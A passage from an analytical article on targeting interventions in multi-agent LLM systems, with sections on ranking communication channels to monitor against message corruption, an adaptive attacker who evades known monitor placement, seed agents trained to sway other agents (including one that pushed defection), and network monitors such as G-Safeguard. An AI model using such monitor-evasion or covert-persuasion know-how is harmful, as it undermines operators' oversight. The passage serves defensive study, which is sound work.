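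In customer service, the ranking came close to the best possible one, which Li and colleagues calculated from the attack results. The table shows the share of successful corruptions that entered through the channels each method selected.

| Monitoring budget | Li and colleagues' full score | Diagram features only | Random choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of channels | 33.9% | 16.9% | 15.5% | 39.6% |
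| 20% of channels | 42.9% | 24.9% | 22.0% | – |

The diagram alone was hardly better than chance at the 10% budget. These figures come from three of the models and five of the shapes. The networks were so small that 10%, rounded up, meant one or two channels, which is why random choice covered more than 10% of the corruptions.

Choosing the right channel stops a corrupted message only if a detector there catches it. When Li and colleagues put a detector on the top-ranked 20% of channels, it prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% when they placed it at random. Monitoring every channel prevented only 34.0%, so by then the detector, not its placement, limited the defence. The detector also flagged about 14% of harmless messages. Accuracy on uncorrupted tasks was 93.3% with the top 20% monitored, 97.4% with random placement and 90.9% with every channel monitored. The test covered only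 ten combinations of model and network shape, and the 95% intervals for attacks prevented overlap, at 21% to 44% for ranked placement and about 0% to 29% for random placement.

An attacker who knows where the monitors are can avoid them. In an adaptive test on the chain, the ring and the hub, the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. When the defender always protected the two top-ranked channels, an attacker who knew only the ranking succeeded 9.2% of the time, because both sides chose the same channels. An attacker who knew which two were protected succeeded 58.3% of the time. When the defender instead drew two at random from the top four before each run, an attacker who knew only the ranking succeeded 12.8% of the time, and one who knew the defender's method still succeeded 47.8% of the time. Li and colleagues advise treating the ranking as security-sensitive.

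Many attackers could not reach every channel. When Li and colleagues limited them to channels that someone could realistically reach, protecting the highest-ranked of these lowered the attack success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub. It made no difference in the ring, the mesh or the hybrid, where the rate was already 5% or less.

The ranking also loses most of its value when agents share their information. In software engineering, it beat random choice by only 1.2 percentage points at both budgets, because every agent could compare a message with the specification. In the debate setting, corruption succeeded only about 7% of the time, and in the random networks, which have many detours, the score was barely related to the damage. The briefing system is closer to customer service, because each worker researches its own part. The two would be less similar if the company gave several workers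 overlapping parts.

Li and colleagues rank channels, not agents, and do not test a way to turn the channel ranking into an agent ranking. Adding up the scores of each agent's outgoing channels would favour the orchestrator, which has four outgoing channels while each worker has one. Averaging the scores would remove that advantage, but would also ignore the orchestrator's wider reach. The score also omits the direction of influence, meaning whether the receiver checks more or less when the sender checks more. A drop in accuracy shows only that the system relies on the channel. An operator could use the ranking to place monitors or decide which links to measure first, but would still have to shift the agents' behaviour to fill in the influence matrix.

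### The sign of the influence

Ilami and Heydari's method of estimating the sign deals with part of the reflection problem. In most of their 1,080 games, an agent could see the past choices of only some of the other nine agents. All ten received the same short summary of the group's last result. If the agents moved together only because of that summary, or because they were copies of one model, an agent's choices should have tracked those of the agents it could not see about as closely as those of the agents it could.

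For each game, they fitted this equation to the change in an agent's action from one round to the next:

change in action = constant + b₁ × (average last action of the agents it saw) + b₂ × (average last action of the agents it did not see) + b₃ × (its own last action)

The last term accounts for the tendency to drift back after an extreme choice. A positive b₁ means imitation, and a negative b₁ means avoidance. Among the five games with imitation, b₁ was largest in the stag hunt, where hunting the stag is rewarded only if all ten agents do it. When the share of visible agents choosing the stag rose by ten percentage points, an agent's chance of choosing it in the next round rose by about 6.6 points. The agents it could not see had almost no effect.

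In the crowded-venue game, where going to a bar pays off only if fewer than 70% of the agents attend, b₁ was −0.10. This is weaker evidence than the imitation results because b₂ was −0.46, which means the agents moved further away from choices they had not seen than from those they had. Ilami and Heydari attribute much of the −0.46 to every agent being told how crowded the bar had been. But the visible agents were part of that crowd, so the same information might also explain the −0.10. Seeing particular agents may have added no further avoidance, or may even have led to a little imitation.

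None of this determines the sign for checking in the briefing system, and only the bar game rewarded avoidance. The operator has to measure the sign by shifting the orchestrator's checking up and then down, counting what the workers do, and repeating the test for each main type of question. The sign can also differ between the two directions of a link. For example, workers might check more when the orchestrator is strict, while the orchestrator might check less when the workers are thorough. A single β cannot represent both signs, so the operator would have to give the individual entries of G their own signs and keep those signs, because they can change which agent is best to adjust.

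### Whether the reinforced action is a good one

Agents may reinforce harmful actions in one another. In the public-goods game that Ilami and Heydari used, each token an agent contributed added 5 to the group's total payoff but returned only 0.5 to that agent. The agents mainly copied one another's low contributions. The group's payoff was about 41% lower when all agents could see one another than when none could.

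| Game | Response to visible agents (b₁) | Group payoff with no links | Group payoff with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option or taking a safe one | +0.16 | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a hidden total | +0.49 | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | +0.66 | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | +0.38 | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | +0.49 | 3,628 | 2,793 |
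| Crowded bar | −0.10 | 192 | 125 |

In the first three games, the choices that attract a single agent broadly serve the group too, and more observation raised the payoff or made no clear difference (the rise in the stag hunt is not statistically significant). In the last three, private and group interests conflict, and more observation lowered the payoff. Agents imitated each other in some games in both groups, so the sign of the influence did not predict whether the group would gain. With only three games in each group, even this perfect split is at the edge of statistical significance. The payoff also did not change steadily as observation increased. In the threshold game, it fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70, and was lowest when every agent could see all the others.

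The pattern of links also affected payoffs in the same three games. Ilami and Heydari compared four patterns, each with 40 links. Two tightly linked groups joined by a bridge had the lowest payoffs in all three games, 13% to 33% below the best pattern. The researchers suggest that each group settled into its own poor behavior and received too little information from the other to correct it, but four patterns are too few to confirm this.

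In the briefing system, the sign of β cannot show whether an action is good. If workers tend to verify more claims when the orchestrator verifies more, β is positive whether we count the claims each agent verifies or the claims it leaves unverified. An update that made the orchestrator verify ten fewer claims would therefore reduce the workers' verification by as much as ten extra claims would have increased it.

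The operator needs a separate measure of whether taking the action more often helps, such as the number of false claims in a sample of finished briefings. More checking may not reduce that number, because an agent that has to verify more claims could pick the easiest ones. If other agents followed its example, the number of claims checked would rise across the network while the doubtful claims still got through.

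## Calculating which agents to adjust

Once the operator has measured the influences and baselines, the calculation is short. Its result depends on whether the operator wants to adjust one agent, remove one or divide a budget among several, and on the resources each adjustment requires. The examples here use the solved star, with β at 0.3, every baseline at 1 and one unit of action equal to ten claims.

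### Adjusting one agent

If the operator can raise one agent's baseline by a fixed amount and wants the most total checking, the best choice is the agent with the largest column sum in the matrix (I − βG)⁻¹. In the star, this is the orchestrator, with a column sum of 3.44, compared with 2.03 for each worker.

For a star with four workers and equal links, the column sums are (1 + 4β)/(1 − 4β²) for the orchestrator and (1 + β)/(1 − 4β²) for a worker. The orchestrator's sum is larger when β is positive and smaller when β is negative. If both adjustments require the same resources, an operator needs to know only the sign of β to choose which agent to adjust.

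The size of β matters when some agents are more burdensome to adjust than others. When β is 0.3, the orchestrator is the better choice unless adjusting it is more than 1.69 times as burdensome as adjusting a worker. When β is 0.1, the limit is 1.27 times. A difference that large is plausible in the briefing system, because all of the orchestrator's checking time delays the briefing.

The operator may also value some agents' checking more than others'. In that case, the operator should multiply each row of the inverse by the value of that agent's checking before adding up the columns. For example, an operator might count only the workers' checks because the orchestrator never opens the sources. Raising the orchestrator's baseline by one then adds 1.88 to the workers' total checking, and raising a worker's adds 1.56. If β were 0.2, the figures would be 0.95 and 1.19, so a worker would be the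 better choice.

Some evidence from language models suggests that a few well-connected agents can matter this much. *NetworkGames* simulated networks in which a small number of hub agents have most of the links. The hubs were under 10% of the population, but their personalities determined how well the group did, and targeting them raised cooperation from 28% to 67%. However, this result is about hubs in a simulated game and doesn't compare column sums with a simpler score.

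### Removing an agent

Ballester and colleagues asked which agent's removal would lower the total most, and called that agent the key player. An operator might ask this about a harmful action that agents pick up from one another, or to find out which agent's failure would cost the most checking. With symmetric links and equal baselines, removing agent i lowers the total by:

cᵢ² / mᵢᵢ

Here cᵢ is the agent's Katz–Bonacich centrality, and mᵢᵢ, its diagonal entry in the inverse, is the effect of its baseline on its own action. The formula gives 3.4375²/1.5625 = 7.56 for the orchestrator and 2.0313²/1.1406 = 3.62 for a worker.

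We can understand the formula by treating removal as a cut in the agent's baseline just large enough to bring its action to zero. The orchestrator's action is 3.4375, and each unit cut from its baseline lowers that action by 1.5625, so the cut must be 3.4375 / 1.5625 = 2.2. Each unit of the cut lowers the total by the column sum, 3.4375, so removing the orchestrator lowers the total by 2.2 × 3.4375 ≈ 7.56.

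The operator can check this by deleting the agent and solving again. Without the orchestrator, nothing influences the four workers, so each worker's action stays at 1 and the total falls from 11.56 to 4. If the operator deletes one worker instead, the orchestrator's action is 2.60 and each remaining worker's is 1.78. The total is then 7.95, which is 3.62 below the original.

The most central agent is not always the key player. Ballester and colleagues give an example with eleven agents. Ten of them form two groups of five, and each agent is linked to every other member of its group. The eleventh is a bridge linked to two agents in each group. The bridge's four neighbours have the most links and the highest centrality.

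| | Centrality, β = 0.1 | Effect of removal, β = 0.1 | Centrality, β = 0.2 | Effect of removal, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Neighbour of the bridge | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Any other agent | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

When influence is weak, removing a neighbour lowers the total most. When influence is strong, removing the bridge lowers it most, because much of the total comes from long routes between the two groups, and all of those routes pass through the bridge.

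Choosing several agents to remove is harder than choosing one, because removing the key player, recalculating and removing the next one can give a poor result. At a β of 0.2, this procedure removes the bridge and then an agent from one of the groups, which lowers the total from 91.7 to 35. Ballester and colleagues report that the best pair is one neighbour of the bridge from each group, and removing those two lowers the total to 24.4. An operator with a small system can try every pair, since twenty agents form only 190 pairs.

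If the links are not symmetric, the row sum times the column sum must replace the squared centrality. In the star where the orchestrator responds to the average of the workers, squaring the row sums would give 1.86 for the orchestrator and 1.99 for a worker, which would favor adjusting a worker. The correct figures are 3.14 and 1.65, which favor the orchestrator. If the baselines are also unequal, the agent's actual action replaces its row sum.

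The formula also assumes that the other agents' baselines and links stay the same. In practice, the company would have to give a removed worker's part of the question to another agent, and it could not run the system without an orchestrator.

Ballester and colleagues also consider holding one agent's action at a fixed level. Removing an agent is the special case where that level is zero. Fixing the level is closer to what an operator might do, and it can reverse the choice of which agent to adjust. Suppose the operator could make one agent verify exactly 40 claims per briefing, whatever the others did. Fixing a worker at 40 would add about 35 claims to the total, while fixing the orchestrator at 40 would add only about 12, because it already verifies 34.

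### Spreading a budget over several agents

How to divide a budget depends on how the cost of an adjustment grows with its size. Economists often assume quadratic costs, so doubling an adjustment quadruples its cost. If yᵢ is the change in agent i's baseline and the budget is 1, the plan must satisfy Σ yᵢ² ≤ 1. The first small change to any agent then costs almost nothing, so it is worth adjusting all of them a little.

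Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020) point out in *Supplement to “Targeting Interventions in Networks”* that, under quadratic costs, an operator maximizes the total by adjusting agents in proportion to their centrality. (If the links are not symmetric, the column sums replace centrality.) In the star, this plan raises the orchestrator's baseline by 0.65 and each worker's by 0.38, which raises the total by 5.32. Adjusting all five agents equally raises the total by 5.17, only 3% less. Using the whole budget on the orchestrator raises it by 3.44.

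With linear costs, an adjustment twice as large uses twice as much of the budget, and the plan must satisfy Σ |yᵢ| ≤ 1. Each unit of budget changes any agent's baseline by the same amount, so the whole budget should go to the agent with the largest column sum. The best plan is now to adjust the orchestrator alone, which adds 3.44, while splitting the budget equally among the agents adds 2.31.

*Network Interventions* uses a third rule, in which the planner pays agents for each unit of their action. The planner therefore also pays an agent more when other agents raise its action. Agents in that paper choose their own links, but the rule can be applied to a star with fixed links. In that case, paying every agent the same rate is best, but only slightly better than the other plans.

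| Plan | Gain with quadratic costs | Gain with linear costs | Gain when paying per unit of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to centrality | 5.32 | 2.45 | 0.92 |
| Equal for all five agents | 5.17 | 2.31 | 0.93 |
| The four workers only | 4.06 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| The orchestrator only | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.89 |

A budget of 1 means something different in each column, so the gains can be compared only within a column. For the same network, adjusting the orchestrator alone is the worst of the four plans under quadratic costs and the best under linear costs. An operator who knew nothing about the network and treated all agents alike would lose only 3% under quadratic costs. The cost rule can matter more than the network, so it makes sense to settle it before paying for hundreds of probes to refine G.

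Quadratic costs are plausible when the easiest changes come first. Galeotti and colleagues derive them for groups whose members each make a yes-or-no choice. The planner first pays the members who are almost indifferent, and each further member costs more to persuade. An agent may be similar if it is already close to verifying some claims but would check others only under strong pressure. The supplement also shows that many smooth cost functions behave like the quadratic one when the budget is small. Linear costs do not, because their marginal cost is positive from the first unit of change.

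Other adjustments fit neither rule. Writing and testing a new instruction takes about as long whether it requires five more claims or fifteen, so most of the effort is fixed. In that case, the operator would do better to list the sets of agents it has the resources to adjust and calculate the total for each.

If the company's budget is for computation, and every verified claim uses the same amount, then the budget alone determines how many claims the system can verify. This holds even for claims that a worker verifies because the orchestrator became stricter. Choosing agents by their column sums saves effort in making adjustments, but it doesn't reduce the computation each check uses.

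The operator could also spend the budget on links, for example by letting the orchestrator send more queries. According to *Network Interventions*, Sun, Zhao and Zhou proved in 2023 that any intervention on links alone has the same outcome as some intervention on individuals alone. In that model, the operator can therefore reach the same outcomes by adjusting only agents, though this may use more of the budget.

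### Maximising the agents' payoffs

The best-known targeting result, by Galeotti and colleagues, is for a planner who wants to maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs. In equilibrium, an agent's gain per unit of action equals its action, so its payoff is aᵢ² − ½aᵢ² = ½aᵢ², plus the outside effect Pᵢ. In the games they concentrate on, the outside effects also add up to a multiple of the squared actions (or to zero). The planner's objective is then:

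W = w Σ aᵢ²

The number w is positive if the planner wants larger actions and negative if it wants smaller ones.

This objective increases with unevenness between agents as well as with their average. Five agents that verify ten claims each have a sum of squares of 500, but if one agent verified all 50 claims, the sum would be 2,500. An operator who just wants more claims verified should use the column sums instead. The sum of squares suits cases where the benefit or harm grows faster than the amount of the action, such as when one agent sending a hundred unwanted messages does more damage than a hundred agents sending one each.

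Galeotti and colleagues solve the problem by splitting any adjustment into principal components, which are the eigenvectors of G. If the operator changes the baselines in the pattern of one component, the equilibrium actions change in the same pattern, multiplied by 1/(1 − βλ), where λ is that component's eigenvalue. Changing one component doesn't affect the others, so the operator can treat each as a separate option for spending money. The star network has three kinds of component.

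| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Orchestrator | Each worker | Effect on actions | Effect on squared actions (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents move together | 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | × 2.5 | × 6.25 |
| Some workers rise and others fall (three components) | 0 | 0 | amounts that cancel out | × 1 | × 1 |
| Orchestrator and workers move in opposite directions | −2 | 0.71 | −0.35 | × 0.625 | × 0.39 |

The main theorem gives the best change in each component under quadratic costs:

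change in component ℓ = b̂ℓ × wαℓ / (μ − wαℓ)

Here b̂ℓ is the amount of that component already present in the baselines, and μ is the shadow price, the rate at which the objective would increase with the budget. Exactly one value of μ makes the plan spend the whole budget. The formula comes from dividing the budget so that spending slightly more on any component would raise the objective by the same amount. A component gets more of the budget if the baselines already contain a lot of it, because the objective is a square and the same increase raises it more when the starting amount is larger. A component also gets more if the network amplifies it strongly.

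For the star with a budget of 1, the best plan raises the orchestrator's baseline by 0.70 and each worker's by 0.36. The plan that maximises the total raises them by 0.65 and 0.38, so the two objectives lead to similar adjustments here.

The star breaks two of the theorem's conditions. Its eigenvalues are not all different, since 0 occurs three times, and its equal baselines contain none of the three patterns with that eigenvalue. The solution still holds because the best plan includes none of those patterns. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2025) allow repeated eigenvalues in a version of the problem with infinitely many players, where the actions and adjustments can change over time. They prove that the solution to this version is close to the best one for large finite networks. This solution is also often easier to calculate, which could help an operator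 with thousands of agents but not one with five.

### How the budget changes the best plan

The plan divides a small budget among the components according to their α and their presence in the baselines. As the budget grows, the plan for raising a good action concentrates on the most amplified component, and the baselines stop affecting the plan.

If actions are complements, that component is the first one. Its entries are the agents' eigenvector centralities, which are high for agents connected to other agents with high centralities. In the star, this component makes the orchestrator's adjustment exactly twice a worker's. With Katz–Bonacich centrality, the ratio is 1.69 when β is 0.3 and approaches 2 as β approaches its limit of 0.5.

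If actions are substitutes, the plan concentrates on the last component, which as far as possible moves neighbours in opposite directions. In the star with β at −0.1 and a budget of 1, the best plan lowers the orchestrator's baseline by 0.09 and raises each worker's by 0.50. The drop in the orchestrator's checking leads the workers to check more.

An operator who wants more checking should be wary of this advice. In the same star, total checking increases most, by 1.98, when the operator raises the orchestrator's baseline by 0.32 and each worker's by 0.47. The plan that lowers the orchestrator's baseline adds 1.81 and is best only for an objective that rewards unevenness. That plan also stops being valid at some budget between 2 and 3, where the formula makes the orchestrator's checking negative. Galeotti and colleagues note that their solution no longer applies once an action would become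 negative.

They also work out when it is safe to ignore the baselines and follow a single component, which they call a simple intervention. For complements and a positive w, the best plan's welfare exceeds the simple plan's by less than a fraction ε if the budget C satisfies:

C > (2‖b̂‖² / ε) × (α₂ / (α₁ − α₂))²

The term ‖b̂‖² is the sum of the squared baselines, which is 5 in the star, and α₁ and α₂ are the two largest amplifications, 6.25 and 1. The bound guarantees a difference of less than 10% when the budget exceeds 3.63. A budget of that size can raise the orchestrator's baseline by 13 claims and each worker's by 7, if they all start at ten. The bound is very cautious here, because the simple plan already comes within 0.01% of the best possible welfare with a budget of 1.

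The required budget depends heavily on the gap between the two largest amplifications. Suppose the company ran two of these stars and connected their orchestrators through a link of weight only 0.1. The two largest amplifications would be 6.75 and 5.81, and the bound for 10% would rise from 3.63 to about 7,600. Using the budget on either star would have nearly the same effect, so the best division between them would depend on their baselines. Galeotti and colleagues find that simple interventions work well in cohesive networks and badly in networks made of nearly separate communities. An operator whose agents work in separate teams should therefore measure the baselines carefully or treat each team as its own problem.

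### Stopping a harmful action

The large-budget result, that the planner should follow eigenvector centrality, holds only for raising an action. A good action can always go higher, so the planner keeps putting more of the budget into the most amplified pattern. Following eigenvector centrality in the other direction is not the way to stop a harmful action, because the action can only go down to zero. If the budget is at least ‖b̂‖², the planner can set every baseline to zero, after which no agent acts and the network has nothing to amplify. Galeotti and colleagues set this case aside as straightforward.

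The next table gives the orchestrator's adjustment in the star network as a multiple of a worker's, both for an operator who wants to raise the sum of squares and for one who wants to lower it.

| Budget | Raising a good action | Lowering a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

With a small budget, the two operators should divide their money the same way. As the budget grows, the plan for the good action approaches the eigenvector ratio of 2, while the plan for the harmful action moves toward equal treatment of all agents.

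To eliminate the action altogether, the operator has to adjust every agent that would take it without encouragement. Any such agent left unadjusted would act even if no others did, and the others might then respond. The operator can use a ranking to decide where to start, but still has to adjust all of these agents.

### Asymmetric influence and uncertain baselines

The components in the main theorem require symmetric links, which an operator will rarely find. For other networks, the supplement by Galeotti and colleagues applies the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into independent patterns, to I − βG. Each pattern has a singular value s and an α of 1/s², so the pattern with the smallest s is amplified most. The supplement numbers the singular values from largest to smallest and recommends the first pattern for large budgets, but the last pattern is the right one by the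 supplement's own formula. Most software also lists the largest first, so the mistake is easy to copy.

In the star where the orchestrator responds to the average of the workers, the smallest singular value is 0.65. In the corresponding pattern, the orchestrator's adjustment is 2.5 times a worker's. An operator who instead used the ordinary first eigenvector of G would adjust all five agents equally, because that eigenvector measures how much each agent is influenced, which is the same for all of them here.

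Uncertainty about the baselines is less of a problem. They might vary from one briefing to the next, or the operator might have only rough estimates of them. Galeotti and colleagues prove that if the operator can only shift the baselines by chosen amounts, the best plan is the one for the average baselines, because the variation changes expected welfare by an amount that the shifts don't affect. This result assumes that G and β are known, so it doesn't cover errors in them.

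The analysis also covers a planner who can change how much the baselines vary but not their averages. With complements, a planner who wants steady behaviour should first reduce the variation that moves all agents together, which could come from an update to a model that several agents share. Suppose each baseline in the star has a variance of 1. The variances of the five actions add up to 9.6 if the baselines vary independently and 28.3 if they rise and fall together. With substitutes the order reverses. At a β of −0.1, the sum is 5.3 with independent variation and 3.9 with common variation, because each agent partly offsets what the others do.

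## Choosing between retraining, replacing and monitoring

Ranking agents by column sums assumes that an adjustment changes only one agent's baseline. This may be nearly true of new instructions, but retraining and replacement can also change an agent's links, and a monitor changes what the other agents receive. The ranking can therefore depend on the kind of adjustment.

### What each adjustment changes

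| Adjustment | Change in the model | Cost and speed | How to undo it | Risk to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The agent's baseline bᵢ, and perhaps its links | Cheap, and they apply from the next briefing | Restore the old text | The agent may neglect its other instructions |
| Retraining | The same, for every agent on the model | Needs training data, computation and fresh tests | Return to the old version | Unrelated skills may change |
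| Replacement | The baseline, the agent's responses (row i of G) and its influence (column i) | Quick if a substitute is ready, but the operator has to measure its links | Reinstate the old agent | The new agent lacks whatever the old one had stored |
| Monitoring | What other agents receive from agent i | Quick to start, but uses computation on every briefing | Switch it off | Delays and false alarms |

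A replacement can check more than the old agent when tested alone and still lower total checking across the network. Suppose the company installs an orchestrator that has a baseline of 2 instead of 1 but responds to the workers only half as strongly. Alone, it verifies 20 claims, compared with 10 for the old one. But in the solved star, with β at 0.3, the total falls from 11.56 to 10.98, because the workers' checking now raises the orchestrator's by less, which in turn raises theirs by less. If the new orchestrator had responded as strongly as the old one, the total would have risen to 15.

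After a worker is retrained or replaced, measuring its links again takes about 96 briefings, with 32 runs for each of three versions (one with the worker shifted, one with the orchestrator shifted and one unaltered). Doing the same for the orchestrator takes 192, because every link in the star begins or ends there.

An average score can hide the side effects of retraining. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained the open model Qwen3-14B to argue for cooperation, then gave the old and new versions two standard tests. On 1,319 maths problems, their scores differed by one problem. On 164 programming problems, both versions solved 83, but each solved 13 that the other failed. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, an operator should compare the two versions task by task, because the new one may do worse on the tasks that matter even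 when the totals are equal.

The method also makes retraining easier to confine and undo, because it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs on top of an unchanged model. An operator can attach an adapter to one agent, leave it off others that run on the same model, and detach it if something goes wrong. The operator needs either access to the model's weights or a supplier that offers adapter training.

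### When several agents share a model

When several agents share a model, the operator should rank models instead of agents, unless it uses separate adapters. A model's score is the sum of its agents' column sums, each multiplied by how far retraining shifts that agent's baseline. In the solved star, if retraining shifts each agent's baseline by one unit, the workers' model scores 8.13 and the orchestrator scores 3.44. The workers' model is therefore the better choice unless retraining it takes more than 2.36 times the resources needed to retrain the orchestrator.

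Sharing a model also makes the choice depend less on β. For single agents with equal costs, whether the orchestrator or a worker was the better choice depended on the sign of β. But a unit shift in all four workers adds 3/(1 − 4β²) more than a unit shift in the orchestrator, and this difference is positive for every β within the star's limits of −0.5 and 0.5. For example, if checks are substitutes and β is −0.1, shifting the workers gains 3.75 and shifting the orchestrator gains 0.63. A model that ran only two of the four workers would also rank above the orchestrator throughout that range. The same reasoning applies to instructions if the four workers share one template.

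However, agents on the same model are also likely to miss the same errors. Suppose a worker and the orchestrator each miss one false claim in ten, and a false claim in a draft reaches the staff only if both miss it. If they err independently, one false claim in a hundred reaches the staff. If both run on one model and miss exactly the same claims, one in ten does, and the orchestrator's check adds nothing. Real pairs of agents probably fall between these extremes. The count of verified claims would not reveal the problem, because both agents did check the claims they missed.

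If all five agents ran on one model, a unit shift in that model would add 11.56, more than any other choice in the example, but the two checks on each claim would have the same blind spots. An operator might accept a lower score in the ranking to keep the orchestrator on a different model from the workers. A monitor should likewise run on a different model from the agent it watches.

A faulty update spreads as effectively as a good one. If retraining accidentally lowered each worker's baseline by one unit, the total would fall by 8.13. The operator can limit this risk by testing the new version on one worker before giving it to the other three.

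### When other organisations run some of the agents

An operator can adjust only its own agents, but it should include other parties' agents in the calculation because influence passes through them. If a supplier runs two of the four workers, the operator should still invert the matrix for all five agents, then compare the columns of the three it controls. The column sums are still 3.44 for the orchestrator and 2.03 for each of the operator's two workers.

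If the operator left out the supplier's workers, it would calculate column sums of 1.95 for the orchestrator and 1.59 for a worker. The orchestrator would still rank first, but by a factor of 1.23 instead of 1.69. If adjusting the orchestrator took 1.5 times the resources of adjusting a worker, the operator would wrongly choose a worker. The error is larger if the supplier runs the orchestrator and the operator leaves it out, because the workers then seem to have no influence on one another and each has a column sum of 1, about half the true figure.

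The entries for outside agents will be less certain than the rest. The operator cannot give a supplier's agent new instructions for a probe, but it can vary what its own agents send and record what comes back. It cannot measure a link between two outside agents. A supplier may change its agent without telling anyone, so the operator should repeat these measurements from time to time.

### Training one agent to persuade the others

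An operator may be able to change outside agents by training one of its own to influence them. Hsing and colleagues call such an agent a seed. They tested the idea in a ten-round game between two teams of five agents. In each round, both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more. Before each choice, the members of a team speak in turn to the whole team, then decide by majority vote.

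The seed was a Qwen3-14B model trained on example speeches that another model, Kimi-K2, produced from 10,000 games. Kimi-K2 was told to answer earlier speakers, argue from the welfare of both teams, and keep cooperating even after the other team had taken advantage. Its speeches were filtered for principled reasoning before training. Qwen3-14B was chosen because its games had the lowest average score among the seven models compared.

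They then tested the seed on three versions of the game that it had not been trained on. Teams of five untrained agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, teams of one seed and four untrained agents in 62.2%, and teams of five seeds in 95.6%.

Part of that rise would happen even if the seed persuaded nobody, because it has one of the five votes. Hsing and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the seed announced its vote but gave no reasons, and cooperation fell to 38%. They conclude that argument drives the effect, but the test does not isolate persuasion, because silencing the seeds must have changed their own votes too. Teams with four silenced seeds cooperated in only 50% of rounds, although four votes are enough to win every time.

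A control experiment also makes the effect look smaller. Hsing and colleagues trained agents in the same way on general reasoning problems, and a single one of these agents raised cooperation to 41%. That leaves about 21 percentage points attributable to what the seed had learned about cooperation. The 41% may be partly chance, since each condition had ten runs and teams with more of these agents cooperated less.

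The best evidence that cooperation spread comes from results that count only the untrained agents. After hearing a single seed, they changed 61 votes from defecting to cooperating and 28 the other way. In a public-goods game, the untrained agents' contributions rose from 58.5 to 65.8 with one seed and to 73.4 with four. So the seeds changed other agents' behaviour, but by less than the rise from 24.8% to 62.2% suggests.

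Some of the effect lasted after the seed was removed. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with one seed, replacing it with an untrained agent lowered cooperation from 92.6% to 64.3%. Hsing and colleagues point out that the agents could still see the results the seed had helped produce, so they may have been responding to that record rather than following a lasting norm.

In the linear model, training a seed raises its baseline and also strengthens its influence on others. If training raised the orchestrator's influence on each worker by half and changed no baselines, the total in the solved star would rise by 5.83, compared with 3.44 for a unit rise in the orchestrator's baseline. An operator who ranked agents only by their current column sums would miss the gain from stronger influence.

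Stronger influence is dangerous if the agent promotes the wrong thing. Hsing and colleagues trained another seed to argue for defection and put it among untrained agents running on LLaMA-3.1-8B, where it cut cooperation from 62% to 13%. Even the cooperative seed may not have helped its own team. They report that the opposing team in the main experiments always defected. Against such a team, cooperating loses 6 points in an ordinary round and defecting loses 3, so cooperating lowers the score of the seed's team even though it raises the two teams' combined score.

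The game also differs from the briefing system in that every team member hears all the others. Hsing and colleagues ran a second simulation, Sugarscape, in which 100 agents trade in pairs. They mixed trained agents with neutral untrained ones.

| Share of trained agents | Successful trades between two untrained agents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8% |
| 20% | 34.5% |
| 40% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 38.2% |

The trained agents hardly affected how the untrained ones dealt with each other, at least until the trained agents made up half the population. The success rates of 91.5% and 21.6% in the paper's abstract compare a fully trained population with a fully untrained one in this simulation, so they don't show whether the effects of training spread to untrained agents. In the briefing system, a worker speaks only to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator is the more plausible seed.

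Retraining may not be necessary. When Hsing and colleagues only instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger commercial model, to cooperate, it raised cooperation more than the seed did. Kimi-K2 raised it less with the same instructions. An operator who can afford a stronger model for one central agent should try giving that model new instructions before paying for training.

### Whether adjusting more agents always helps

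In the team game, cooperation rose with every added seed. By contrast, *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) reports that cooperation was highest at an intermediate share of steering agents in a mathematical model of human populations.

In the model, people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People occasionally copy a neighbour, with a slight preference for those who are doing well. Bots occupy random positions in the network. The more effective kind of bot cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

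If each person has k neighbours and cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, cooperation becomes more common than defection once the share of these bots exceeds:

((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

In the main example, k is 4 and c/b is about 0.29, so the threshold is about 5%. Cooperation keeps rising until bots make up roughly 40% to 50% of the network, then declines. A moderate number of bots protects cooperators from the defectors around them, but too many break up groups of cooperators and leave defectors with few cooperating neighbours to copy.

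An operator should not use 40% to 50% as a target for AI agents. The decline occurs in a version of the model where people copy only other people, but the untrained agents in the team game responded directly to the seeds. The formula also assumes that success has only a very weak effect on whom people copy. The result seems more relevant to agents that work among a company's staff or customers, though even there it doesn't show which positions to choose. Fu and colleagues placed the bots at random in their main analysis and call strategic placement "a highly nontrivial yet important question".

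### Monitoring a central agent

Because a monitor is quick to install, an operator can use one while preparing a slower adjustment such as retraining.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors a whole network. After each round of messages, a classifier looks for agents under attack, and the system cuts their outgoing links before the next round. The classifier has to learn from labelled examples of attacks. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs no such examples because it flags the agents whose replies differ most from the rest of the group. Miao, Liu and colleagues tested both methods on star networks in which three agents were pushing wrong answers to common-sense questions. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 50.3% with no defence, 22.0% with BlindGuard and 19.3% with G-Safeguard.

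In one of these star networks, BlindGuard flagged the centre, which was harmless, after an attack from an outer agent had already reached it. Cutting the centre's outgoing links still stopped the spread, because the outer agents had no links to one another.

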